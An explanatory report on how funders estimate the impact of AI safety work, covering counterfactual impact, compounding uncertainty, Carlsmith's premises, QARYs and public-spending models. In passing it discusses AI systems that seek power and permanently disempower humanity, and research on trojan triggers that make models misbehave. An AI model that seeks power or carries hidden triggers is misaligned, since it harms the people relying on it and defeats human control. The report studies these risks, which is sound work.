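# Reliability of quantitative impact estimates for AI safety interventions

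## What is an impact estimate for AI safety work, and how is one built?

An impact estimate is a number for how much good a piece of work does compared with what would have happened without it. Charity evaluators have long produced such estimates for health programmes in poor countries, usually as a cost per life saved. Some funders and researchers now attempt the same for AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm. They ultimately express impact as a reduction in the probability of an AI catastrophe, usually meaning human extinction or a disaster close to it.

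People make these estimates to help funders choose between projects on a limited budget. A common unit lets a funder compare a research laboratory with a training course or a lobbying campaign. Writing out the calculation also lets others see and dispute the assumptions behind a grant.

### Basic terms

The *expected value* of a grant is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A grant with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 99% chance of saving none has an expected value of ten lives, although ten is not a possible outcome. Many AI safety estimates also involve a small chance of a very large benefit.

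*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens with an intervention and what would have happened without it. If a funder pays for a study that a university would otherwise have paid for, the funder's counterfactual impact is only what the university does with the money it saved, however good the study is.

Dividing that impact by its cost gives *cost-effectiveness*. The inverse is a price, such as dollars per life saved. The average price can differ from the marginal price, which is the price of saving one more life. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2021) illustrates this with a hypothetical distribution of malaria nets. The first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves lives at $5,000 each. The next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves lives at $8,000 each. The average price is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first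 $1 million pays the marginal price of $8,000.

A *basis point* is one hundredth of a percentage point. Here it measures changes in the probability of an AI catastrophe, so cutting the risk from 10% to 9.99% removes one basis point. A *prior* is what someone believes about an intervention's value before seeing an estimate of it. Someone who thinks that most research programmes change little has a low prior for any new one, and must decide how far a high estimate should shift that view.

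### Outcomes and outputs

GiveWell separates a donation's outputs (the measurable activities it funds, such as delivering nets) from its outcomes (the final good that follows, such as deaths averted).

AI safety estimates divide in the same way. Some estimate the outcome itself, in basis points. Others measure only an output, such as people trained, papers published, or hours that an audience spent watching videos about AI risk. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, counts quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), or years of research weighted for quality.

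Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, reviewed ten ways of setting a bar for grants against existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He had done the work some years earlier for SoGive, a charity research group. He recommended estimating outputs, such as trainees or papers, and gave only a "maybe" to estimating the reduction in risk directly. An evaluator can count outputs, but a funder who must choose between twenty trainees and three papers needs a way to weigh one against the other. Sempere concedes that this leads back to judging relative value or risk, so the funder still has to make that judgement, the hardest step, explicitly or by instinct.

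### A worked example

An evaluator estimates the impact of a hypothetical $10 million research programme by breaking its path to impact into five factors, putting a number on each and multiplying the numbers.

| Factor | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe without further work | 10% | 10% |
| Share of that risk that this kind of research addresses | 30% | 3% |
| Chance that the research succeeds | 10% | 0.3% |
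| Chance that AI developers adopt the result | 30% | 0.09% |
| Chance that it would not have happened anyway | 20% | 0.018% |

The product is 0.00018, or 1.8 basis points. Dividing $10 million by 1.8 gives about $5.6 million per basis point.

Each percentage is conditional on the rows above it. The 30% for adoption is the chance that developers adopt the result if the research succeeds, which may be quite different from the chance that they adopt safety research in general. An evaluator who multiplies five unconditional probabilities instead will usually get the wrong product.

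The 1.8 basis points are an expected value, not a reduction in risk that the programme might actually achieve. Multiplying the last three factors gives a 0.6% chance that the research works, developers use it and nobody else would have supplied it. In that case, the risk of catastrophe falls by three percentage points, from 10% to 7%. In the other 99.4% of cases, the programme makes no difference to the risk. Even the three-point reduction is generous, since it assumes that a success removes the whole share of the risk that the research addresses.

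The last factor makes the estimate counterfactual. Without it, the product would be 9 basis points, and each basis point would appear to cost about $1.1 million, a fifth of the estimated price. Evaluators will choose a low value if they expect AI companies to do the same research anyway, and a high one if they think the topic is neglected. Either value is a guess, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the funding.

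Estimators can also work from the top down, as Sempere does for the AI safety community as a whole. He supposes that it has reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, that it has between 300 and 10,000 members, that each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year, and that the average career so far has lasted three to seven years. The result is a cost of between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduction. The range is this wide because the uncertainties in the inputs compound. He prefers this method because the effect of a whole field is large enough to picture, while the chance that one researcher averts a catastrophe is too small to judge intuitively. The method gives an average for the field, so a funder looking at a particular programme still has to judge whether it is better or worse than that average.

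Whether $5.6 million is a good price for a basis point depends on what the funder compares it with. Sempere collected figures from other people and from his own earlier work, ranging from about $100 million to more than $70 billion per basis point. He suspects that people value such projects too highly because they confuse different questions. One is how much a basis point would be worth if the alternative were saving lives through global health charities. With eight billion people alive, a basis point of extinction risk equals 800,000 expected deaths, which at $5,000 per life comes to $4 billion. Another is how cheaply the available money can buy a basis point. Sempere compares this to buying headphones. He once valued a good pair at $6,000 or more, but he has no reason to pay that much when excellent ones cost less than $500.

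For a funder choosing among AI safety projects, the second question is the relevant one. Sempere's own answer is about $5.4 million per basis point, which he got by dividing all the money he thought was available for reducing existential risk ($3 billion to $15 billion) by the total risk he estimated (7% to 30%). He would expect funders to eagerly take anything at that price. The invented programme, at $5.6 million per basis point, costs slightly more than that, but it looks very cheap against the $4 billion figure.

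### How this differs from malaria nets

Estimates for malaria nets are built by the same kind of multiplication. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, which describes a $96 million grant that GiveWell recommended in December 2024, includes a simplified calculation for Nigeria. In it, $1 million reaches about 49,500 children under five, at $20.20 each. GiveWell subtracts the 22% who would have slept under a net anyway, which leaves about 38,500. It then multiplies by 1.2 years of protection, a malaria death rate of 0.68% and a 55% reduction in those deaths, which gives about 170 young children's deaths averted. After further adjustments, some upward and some downward, the cost per life saved is about $4,300.

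These inputs are also uncertain. GiveWell's middle range for the death rate alone runs from 0.34% to 1.02%, which moves the grant from 7 to 22 times as cost-effective as handing out cash, and GiveWell admits that it does not deeply understand why its sources on malaria deaths disagree. But every input concerns something that happens many times, so researchers can survey households to see who sleeps under a net, estimate deaths region by region, and compare places that received nets with places that did not.

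An AI catastrophe happens at most once. Evaluators who put the risk this century at 10% and at 1% would both expect a safe century, so that outcome would do little to show which estimate was better. The invented programme lowers the probability from 10% to 9.982%. We observe only one history, which cannot reveal a reduction that small or show which programme caused it.

No one can run a trial that directly measures an intervention's effect on existential risk, since it would need several copies of the world. Sempere considers trials on outputs instead. An evaluator might test whether lobbying leads to new laws, or whether people who narrowly won a place on a fellowship later do better than people who narrowly missed one. He thinks most work on existential risk offers too few cases for this, though fellowships are a partial exception because an evaluator can pool several cohorts. Even a clean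 result might show only that fellows produce more research, not whether that research lowers the risk.

Estimators of AI safety work also get little chance to learn from their errors. Someone who overstates the effect of bed nets can find out from later surveys, if somebody commissions them. GiveWell acknowledged that it had not followed up extensively on most of its past grants to the Against Malaria Foundation, and planned to do more from 2025. Someone who overstates the value of AI safety research by a factor of ten may work for thirty years without finding evidence against the number. Sempere writes that estimating risk reduction directly departs from scientific practice and relies on subjective Bayesian estimation, in which the numbers express the estimator's own degrees of belief. Other people may not accept those numbers, and he warns that even the estimator may stop trusting them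 if the exercise is pushed far enough.

### The money at stake

Funding guided by such judgements has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder in the field. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its giving to all causes in 2025 at just over $1 billion.

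Individual grants have grown as well. Coefficient Giving approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, for Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend). It also approved $10 million towards an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, the same amount as the invented programme's budget. It approved the institute's grant 12 days after the first conversation.

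Other funders are smaller but are also growing. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025. Rough projections for 2026 are about $350 million for Longview, $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation (the non-profit that holds a large stake in OpenAI) and $100 million for Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit. Some of that money will go to causes other than AI safety.

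Much larger amounts may follow from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude and listed its shares in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock and that the company's matching gifts would add roughly $53 billion, at a share price of $95. The seven founders have separately promised 80% of their equity, which Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values at $112 billion at the offer price. Their promise is not legally binding. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and it is unclear which causes they will choose. An early 2026 article in Transformer, *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, named AI safety non-profits, political campaigns and global health charities as likely recipients.

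The invented example's cost of $5.6 million per basis point cannot hold if even a modest share of this money is spent. At that rate, $5.6 billion would remove the entire 10% risk, and the employees' pledges with their matches come to more than thirteen times that amount. As the best projects reach the limit of what they can use, each further basis point costs more than the last. Sempere's bar of $5.4 million also depends on the scale of funding. It assumes at most $15 billion in total, and funders could reasonably pay more per basis point if the field had more money.

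Governments also need impact estimates to decide how much to spend on AI safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates from standard values of life that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it. The 5% figure depends on how effective the spending is, which is what an impact estimate is meant to provide.

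The same philanthropic money also has well-studied uses. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announces that Coefficient Giving and its partner foundation Good Ventures are adding $3.5 billion for the charities GiveWell recommends, including $2 billion for malaria. If the catastrophe in the invented example would kill everyone, the programme averts an expected 1.44 million deaths at about $7 each, compared with roughly $4,300 per death averted by nets in Nigeria. Coefficient Giving is buying more nets, whereas a funder who gave both numbers equal credence and cared only about deaths averted would stop buying them.

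## What happens when several uncertain factors are multiplied?

An estimate that the invented research programme would remove 1.8 basis points of risk doesn't show how uncertain each of the five inputs is. Suppose the evaluator can only give each input a range that spans a factor of ten, with 90% confidence that the right value lies inside it. For the chance that the research succeeds, a central value of 10% would have a range from about 3% to 32%. The product of five such inputs is far less certain than any one of them.

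### How the errors combine

Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. If the errors in the five factors are independent, so that an error in one doesn't help predict errors in the others, the variances of the logarithms also add. The width of the range on the log scale then grows with the square root of the number of factors. Each factor's range covers one order of magnitude, so the product's range covers √5, or about 2.24, orders of magnitude, and its upper end is 172 times its lower end. The 90% interval runs from 0.14 to 24 basis points, and the corresponding cost per basis point runs from $73 million down to about $0.4 million.

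If the uncertainty about each factor follows a lognormal distribution, so does the uncertainty about the product. With other distributions, the product of many independent factors still tends towards a lognormal, as long as no single factor dominates the uncertainty.

If the errors in the factors are independent, the combined interval stays fairly narrow because an overestimate of one factor often offsets an underestimate of another. Errors in the same direction do not offset each other, and in the extreme case the five ranges multiply.

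| Correlation between each pair of errors | 90% interval (basis points) | Width of interval | Mean (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 to 24 | 172-fold | 6.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 to 82 | about 2,000-fold | 27 |
| 1 | 0.006 to 570 | 100,000-fold | about 820 |

The factors are probably somewhat correlated. An evaluator who is generally too hopeful about AI safety research will probably overrate both its chance of success and its chance of adoption. The correlation can also be negative, which narrows the interval. For example, AI companies that care about safety are more likely to adopt a result, but also more likely to have done the research anyway.

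### The mean and the median

A lognormal distribution has a long upper tail, which pulls its mean above its median. The mean equals the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. Here σ is 0.70 for each factor and 1.57 for the product of independent factors, so the mean is about 3.4 times the median. If an evaluator simulates the product by repeatedly drawing a random value for each factor, nearly four-fifths of the results will fall below the mean. The highest tenth of results account for 61% of the mean, and the lower half for only 6%. The mean therefore depends largely on the evaluator's assumptions about the upper tail, where evidence is usually thinnest.

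If the five percentages are means and their errors are independent, their product of 1.8 basis points is the programme's expected value, and the median is only about 0.5. If they are medians, 1.8 is the median and the expected value is 6.1. An evaluator who writes down a "best guess" may not know whether it is a mean or a median, and the difference can decide a grant. With an expected value of 1.8 basis points, the programme narrowly misses Sempere's threshold of about $5.4 million per basis point. With 6.1, it costs $1.6 million per basis point and easily meets the threshold.

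Multiplying the factors' means gives the wrong answer when the factors are correlated. For example, if two factors are each equally likely to be 10% or 50%, each has a mean of 30%, and the product of the means is 9%. But if they are always both high or both low, the average product is 13%.

An evaluator who calculates the cost per basis point of risk reduction in every simulated draw and then averages those costs will get about $19 million. Dividing the $10 million budget by the average reduction in risk gives $1.6 million per basis point. The $1.6 million figure is the right one for a funder who wants the largest expected reduction for the money, because the $19 million figure gives most weight to draws in which the programme does almost nothing.

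The lognormal also allows probabilities above 100%. In this example, about 4% of the draws for each of the two 30% factors exceed 100%, and about 9% of all draws contain at least one such value. Capping those values at 100% lowers the mean from 6.1 to 5.5 basis points, and discarding them and drawing again lowers it to 4.5. The median changes little. Capping matters much more when errors are perfectly correlated. It then cuts the mean from about 820 basis points to about 120, because most of the uncapped mean came from impossible draws. Evaluators can avoid the problem by choosing distributions that stay between 0 and 100%.

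### Carlsmith's six premises

The first factor in the example, the chance of a catastrophe, is often a product too. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at Open Philanthropy, broke one path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability conditional on the ones before it. Others have since assigned their own probabilities to the same premises, including the AI safety researcher Nate Soares in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The forecasting company Good Judgment also asked superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate them. Carlsmith (2023) reported their median answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

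| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI that plans and understands power becomes feasible | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
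| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **69%** | **0.2%** |

Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable. It ranged from about 0.1% to 40% with low and high values for the premises, and his central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, without publishing new values for the premises. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by 15% of its value, for example from 40% to 46%, is enough to double the product.

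### The multiple-stage fallacy

Calculations of this form may come out too low. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued this in a 2016 Facebook post and called the error the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to just under 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of winning the nomination, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's figures for the remaining two.

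Yudkowsky argued that people who multiply the probabilities of many stages tend to get too low an answer because they estimate the late stages without assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. He said they also overlook other routes to the same outcome. And because they prefer middling probabilities, anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into more stages.

Conditioning is hard even for someone who knows the rule. Suppose a candidate must pass six stages and has a 10% chance of being strong. A strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing each stage, and any other candidate has a 40% chance. Before the race, his chance of passing any given stage is 45%, and multiplying six such chances gives 0.8%. The correct answer is 5.7%, about seven times as high, because each stage he passes makes it more likely that he is strong. After he has passed four stages, for example, his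 chance of passing the fifth is 77%.

Soares suspected that Carlsmith had made the same mistake. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2^n, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares's own estimate was 77% with a three-premise version of the argument and 69% with six premises.

Carlsmith had anticipated some of this. He tried a version with three premises and another that argued for survival instead of catastrophe, and got about the same answer each time. Neither version is much of a check, because he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent across them all. Soares added that the argument for survival had the opposite bias, because it has humanity surviving if any one of six things goes right. He proposed listing conditions for survival that must all hold, such as enough time to prepare,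 a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would put survival at 22.5%.

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes a related argument about another model of AI risk, with several layers. Because of how the layers relate to each other, he argues, someone with no view about the individual layers should give catastrophe a higher probability than they might at first.

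In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith defended the method by arguing that some claims do require many things to go a certain way. For example, nobody should give much credence to a forecast that a person will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark. When stages share a cause, he would make that cause a premise, for instance by asking how likely it is that Trump is an unusually effective campaigner. He also doubted that routes outside his six premises accounted for as much as half of the risk.

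The evidence that splitting a question into premises lowers the answer is mixed. When Good Judgment's superforecasters estimated the overall probability directly, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the premises. Yudkowsky would expect a gap in this direction, but part of it may be because a product of medians can differ from the median of each person's product. However, a comment under Yudkowsky's post quotes a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters there split questions this way all the time.

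The fallacy also explains little of the gap between Soares and the superforecasters. Their products for the first three premises differ by less than a factor of two, at 77% for Soares and 42% for the superforecasters, but their products for the last three are 90% and 0.5%. The superforecasters put the chance of humanity losing power at 5%, given that AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, which is far from the middling estimates that produce the fallacy. The two sides disagree about how well people would contain AI systems that had begun to seek power.

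In the invented programme, an evaluator who underestimates every factor by a fifth gets a third of the correct product, and one who overestimates every factor by a quarter gets three times the correct product. These errors are correlated: they all go in the same direction, so each additional factor makes the error in the product larger.

### An empty galaxy

Multiplying single best guesses can also hide a large chance that the product is close to zero. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) showed this for the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the share of suitable planets on which life begins. Many published estimates are large, which makes the apparent absence of aliens look like a paradox.

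"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" begins with a toy model in which nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2, multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at any one star. Setting every factor to its midpoint of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion per star. With 100 billion stars, the expected number with intelligent life is 100, and the probability of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10^44. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead leaves the galaxy empty 21% of the time. The expected number is still 100, because the factors are independent and each has a mean of 0.1, but the median is about nine.

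For the real equation, the researchers collected published estimates of each factor, then repeatedly picked one at random for each factor and multiplied them. The resulting number of civilisations had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, with a 30% chance of being below one. When they used their own ranges instead of the published estimates, the mean was 27 million, the median was 0.32, and the chance of a number below one rose to 52%.

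Most of the spread came from one factor, the rate at which life begins, to which they gave a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They converted that rate into a probability with a formula whose result cannot exceed 100%, which avoids the impossible values in the invented programme. Because this factor was so uncertain, the product did not follow a lognormal distribution. They treated the factors as independent, and found only modest effects in the two cases of correlation they examined.

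### The same method applied to AI risk

Bates, a health economist who writes online as Froolow, applied the method to AI in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. He entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that wanted to test its own estimates of AI risk. He asked 42 people from online communities interested in the subject to assign probabilities to a version of Carlsmith's premises. His questions assumed that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) and excluded catastrophes that people deliberately cause with AI.

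Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. The respondents' direct estimates averaged 23.2%, again higher. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked a random respondent's answer to each of the six questions and multiplied the answers. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5% of them. His headline figure was 1.6%.

When several probabilities are multiplied, one very low value makes the whole product small, and the other values can't offset it because none can exceed 100%. For example, six probabilities of 60% multiply to about 5%. Changing one of them to 10% and another to 100% lowers the product to about 1%.

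The headline figure depends heavily on how Bates averaged the simulations. He used the geometric mean of the odds, which averages their logarithms and so gives more weight to very low risks than an ordinary mean does. The ordinary mean of the same simulations is 9.65%. Sampling the answers independently does not change this mean, so multiplying the ordinary averages of the survey answers gives almost the same result, 9.74%. The 18.7% figure was higher because Bates had also used the geometric mean of odds to average the answers to each question.

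The ordinary mean is the better guide for a funder's decision. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 30%, a fair bet on catastrophe would be priced at a probability of 15.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 6%. The geometric mean can be reasonable for pooling several people's forecasts of one event, and Bates's data did begin as forecasts. He considers the choice of average secondary and thinks funders should look at the whole distribution and spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low.

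His distribution also has weaknesses. Mixing answers from different people removes any correlation between one person's answers, and Bates describes the method as very brittle when the factors are correlated. A few extreme answers also had a large effect, since dropping outliers, including the lowest tenth of the answers to each question, raised the geometric mean to about 7%. More fundamentally, the spread measures how much 42 people disagree. If half of them answered 1% and half 99%, it would not follow that the world must be either very safe or very dangerous.

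The spread of possible risks still matters for an impact estimate if the programme's chance of success depends on the level of risk. Suppose that the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 30%, and that research has a 20% chance of success if the risk is low but only 5% if it is high, because the technical problem is harder. Multiplying the average risk (15.5%) by the average chance of success (12.5%) gives 1.9%. Multiplying the two figures within each case and then averaging the results gives 0.85%, less than half as much.

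## How much of the answer rests on inputs nobody can check?

In the calculations so far, every input to the invented research programme has had the same tenfold range. In practice, an evaluator can look up some inputs and learn about others later, but will never get good evidence about the rest. *Sensitivity analysis* helps show which inputs matter. The evaluator changes one input, holds the others fixed and records how much the result changes. A broader form of this analysis uses simulations that vary every input at once.

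When an estimate is a simple product of factors, halving any factor halves the result. Some factors therefore add more uncertainty than others only because the evidence leaves them a wider plausible range.

| Input | Possible evidence | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Costs, number of participants | Accounts, attendance records | During the programme |
| Career changes, research results, adoption by developers | Surveys, publication records, comparison groups | Years later, and only in part |
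| Chance of a catastrophe, share of the risk averted, value of the future | Argument and expert judgement | Too late to guide the grant, if ever |

Suppose later evidence established exactly how likely the invented programme was to succeed, to be adopted, and to achieve something that would not have happened anyway. Settling these last three factors would narrow the 90% interval from 172-fold to 26-fold. The remaining uncertainty comes from the chance of a catastrophe and the share of that risk that the research addresses, and no follow-up study would reduce it.

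### Quality-adjusted research years

An estimate can leave out the step in the last row of the table. The Center for AI Safety did this in July 2023, when it published models of training programmes, competitions and conference events. It measured their benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) because converting research into basis points would have required strong assumptions.

One QARY is a year of work (50 weeks of 40 hours) done in the present by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is research on making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. Weights convert other work into this unit. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of one. Research on trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave,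 counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness, and some topics have a weight of zero.

For each participant, the model adds up research over 60 years:

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

The benefit is the difference between the estimates with and without the programme. In the Center's simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. The programme leads them to work on adversarial robustness for 58 years instead of on something irrelevant. Each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme adds 11.6, or 58 per $1 million.

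The results for more realistic programmes varied enormously. NeurIPS is a large annual conference on machine learning.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Comparison: one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
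| Comparison: one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (a competition) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social event's estimated cost-effectiveness is about 6,000 times that of the Atlas Fellowship. Part of this advantage comes from its low cost of about $15 per attendee, which is easy to check, but its benefit is much harder to verify. A reader who went through the code found that, in the model, the event raised the average relevance of attendees' research from 0.206 to 0.257, which came to about half a QARY for each of roughly 300 people. The reader was surprised that a social could do so much. The Center's rough count of attendees included everyone who stayed for more than five minutes.

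To produce the relevance figures, the Center asked people with experience of the programmes which topics participants worked on before and after, then combined the answers with its own view of how relevant each topic was. It acknowledged that this was not a robust method for such an important input, and recommended comparing participants' research records with those of a control group. Such a study could show whether people who went to the social changed topics, but not whether trojans deserve ten times the weight of adversarial robustness.

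*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) estimated that a programme's impact could differ by a factor of 1,000 between two plausible views about relevance. Changes to less disputed inputs, such as labour costs and job prospects, nearly always moved the results by less than a factor of about three. However, some of those changes were small, such as varying students' job prospects by a factor of only 1.3.

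Readers also questioned the two comparison figures. One thought a year of a scientist's work should be worth far less than 84 QARYs. The Center replied that it had assumed someone ten times as able as the average researcher, who switches from irrelevant work to a topic with ten times the standard relevance. Multiplying these factors gives 100, and deductions for time and productivity reduce it to 84. Another reader could not find the tenfold ability in the published code, where every ability setting appeared to be 1. Without that assumption, funding a scientist would yield about 17 QARYs per $1 million instead of 170, which is less than even the summer course.

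The Center described most of its inputs as first guesses, often second-hand and made after little thought. It had not discussed the Atlas figures with the main organisers, who were too busy, so it tried to err on the side of optimism when deeply unsure about programmes run by others. It offered the models as a starting point for discussion and did not want funding decisions to rest on them alone. The models also include only the value of research, so they assign no value to a lobbyist's work.

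### The research discount rate

The *research discount rate*, the rate at which research loses value the later it happens, has an especially large effect on these models' estimates. The Center set it at 20% a year. At that rate, a year of research done eight years from now, roughly when a current third-year undergraduate would finish a PhD, is worth 0.8⁸, or 17%, of a year done today.

Someone who thinks that research becomes 20% more valuable each year would value a research year now at only 0.23 of a research year eight years from now. Someone who thinks it becomes 20% less valuable each year would put that figure about 26 times higher, or (1.2 ÷ 0.8)⁸.

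There are reasonable arguments both for valuing early safety research more than later research and for the reverse. The Center argued that research fields often grow exponentially at first, so people who join early have a large influence on what follows. It guessed that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, would have 20% more researchers if it had started a year earlier. It thought even 30% was plausible, especially for someone who expects advanced AI soon. At that rate, one year of work now is worth 17 years of work done eight years from now. The opposing view is that the most useful safety research needs more advanced models and better concepts, so effort spent too early is partly wasted.

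The choice matters most when a funder compares students with professionals. Before any adjustment for time, the Center estimated 18,000 QARYs per $1 million for undergraduate stipends and 5,500 for the Trojan Detection Challenge. Accounting for discounting, changes in productivity over a career and people leaving the field reduced the estimate for stipends about 50-fold, to 340, and the one for the challenge 14-fold, to 390, which put the challenge slightly ahead. Comparisons between programmes for people at the same career stage are much safer, because a wrong discount rate affects both sides about equally.

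### How well does spending work?

Jones's argument for large public spending on AI risk depends on a different unknown, which is how much risk the spending would remove. In the full model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction at the end of a ten-year period. In the main case, the risk is 1% if nobody spends to reduce it, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Returns diminish, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.

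With these inputs, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one input at a time gives very different answers.

| Change from the main case | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| Only 10% of the risk is removable | 0 |
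| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 10% of the removable risk | 0 |

When spending is more effective, the optimal amount can be lower because less money is enough. But below a certain effectiveness, even the first dollar isn't worth spending. In Jones's equations, that threshold is reached when spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk.

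Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. These results depend on how he chose to draw the inputs. He made every effectiveness between 0 and 99% equally likely, so only about 15% of the draws fell below 15%. No data favour that choice over spreading the probability evenly on a log scale from 0.1% to 99%, as someone who didn't know even the order of magnitude might do. About 73% of the draws would then fall below 15%, and the best level of spending would be zero much more often.

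The main case assumes that reducing risk is extremely expensive. In an interview with Jones, Gilson (2026) puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion, so a full year's GDP is about $31 trillion. In the model, spending that much reduces risk by 25 basis points, which works out to about $1.2 trillion per basis point. The invented research programme costs $5.6 million per basis point, about 200,000 times less.

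Jones's recommended total also seems too high on his own assumptions. He values removing all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP, but recommends spending 15.8% a year for ten years, or 158% in total. He appears to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of only one. If he counted all ten years, the best spending in his main case would be zero, and spending would be worthwhile only if the initial risk exceeded about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was higher, at 5% or 10% depending on the question. His simpler calculation, which gives 5% of GDP a year, does spread the cost over the whole period, but it assumes that the money removes the entire risk.

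Jones told Gilson that he could not give the exact number, only that it was far above current spending. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) was less cautious in the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), concluding from Jones's paper that the United States should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more on AI safety. The comparison used a figure of just over $100 million for global spending in 2024, although Coefficient Giving alone committed more than that. A reader objected that Jones values a life at $10 million, while charities can save one for about $5,000. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was addressing policymakers, who routinely use such values for their own citizens. That explains the $10 million, but not how effective the spending would be, which the headline leaves out.

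### The value of the future

Some arguments for AI safety grants also count people who may live in the far future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that in today's most important decisions, the best options are those that are best for the far future. For AI safety, one of their examples, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse, and suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would therefore reduce the risk by at least 0.001 percentage points. At that rate, reducing it by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) would cost at most $10 billion.

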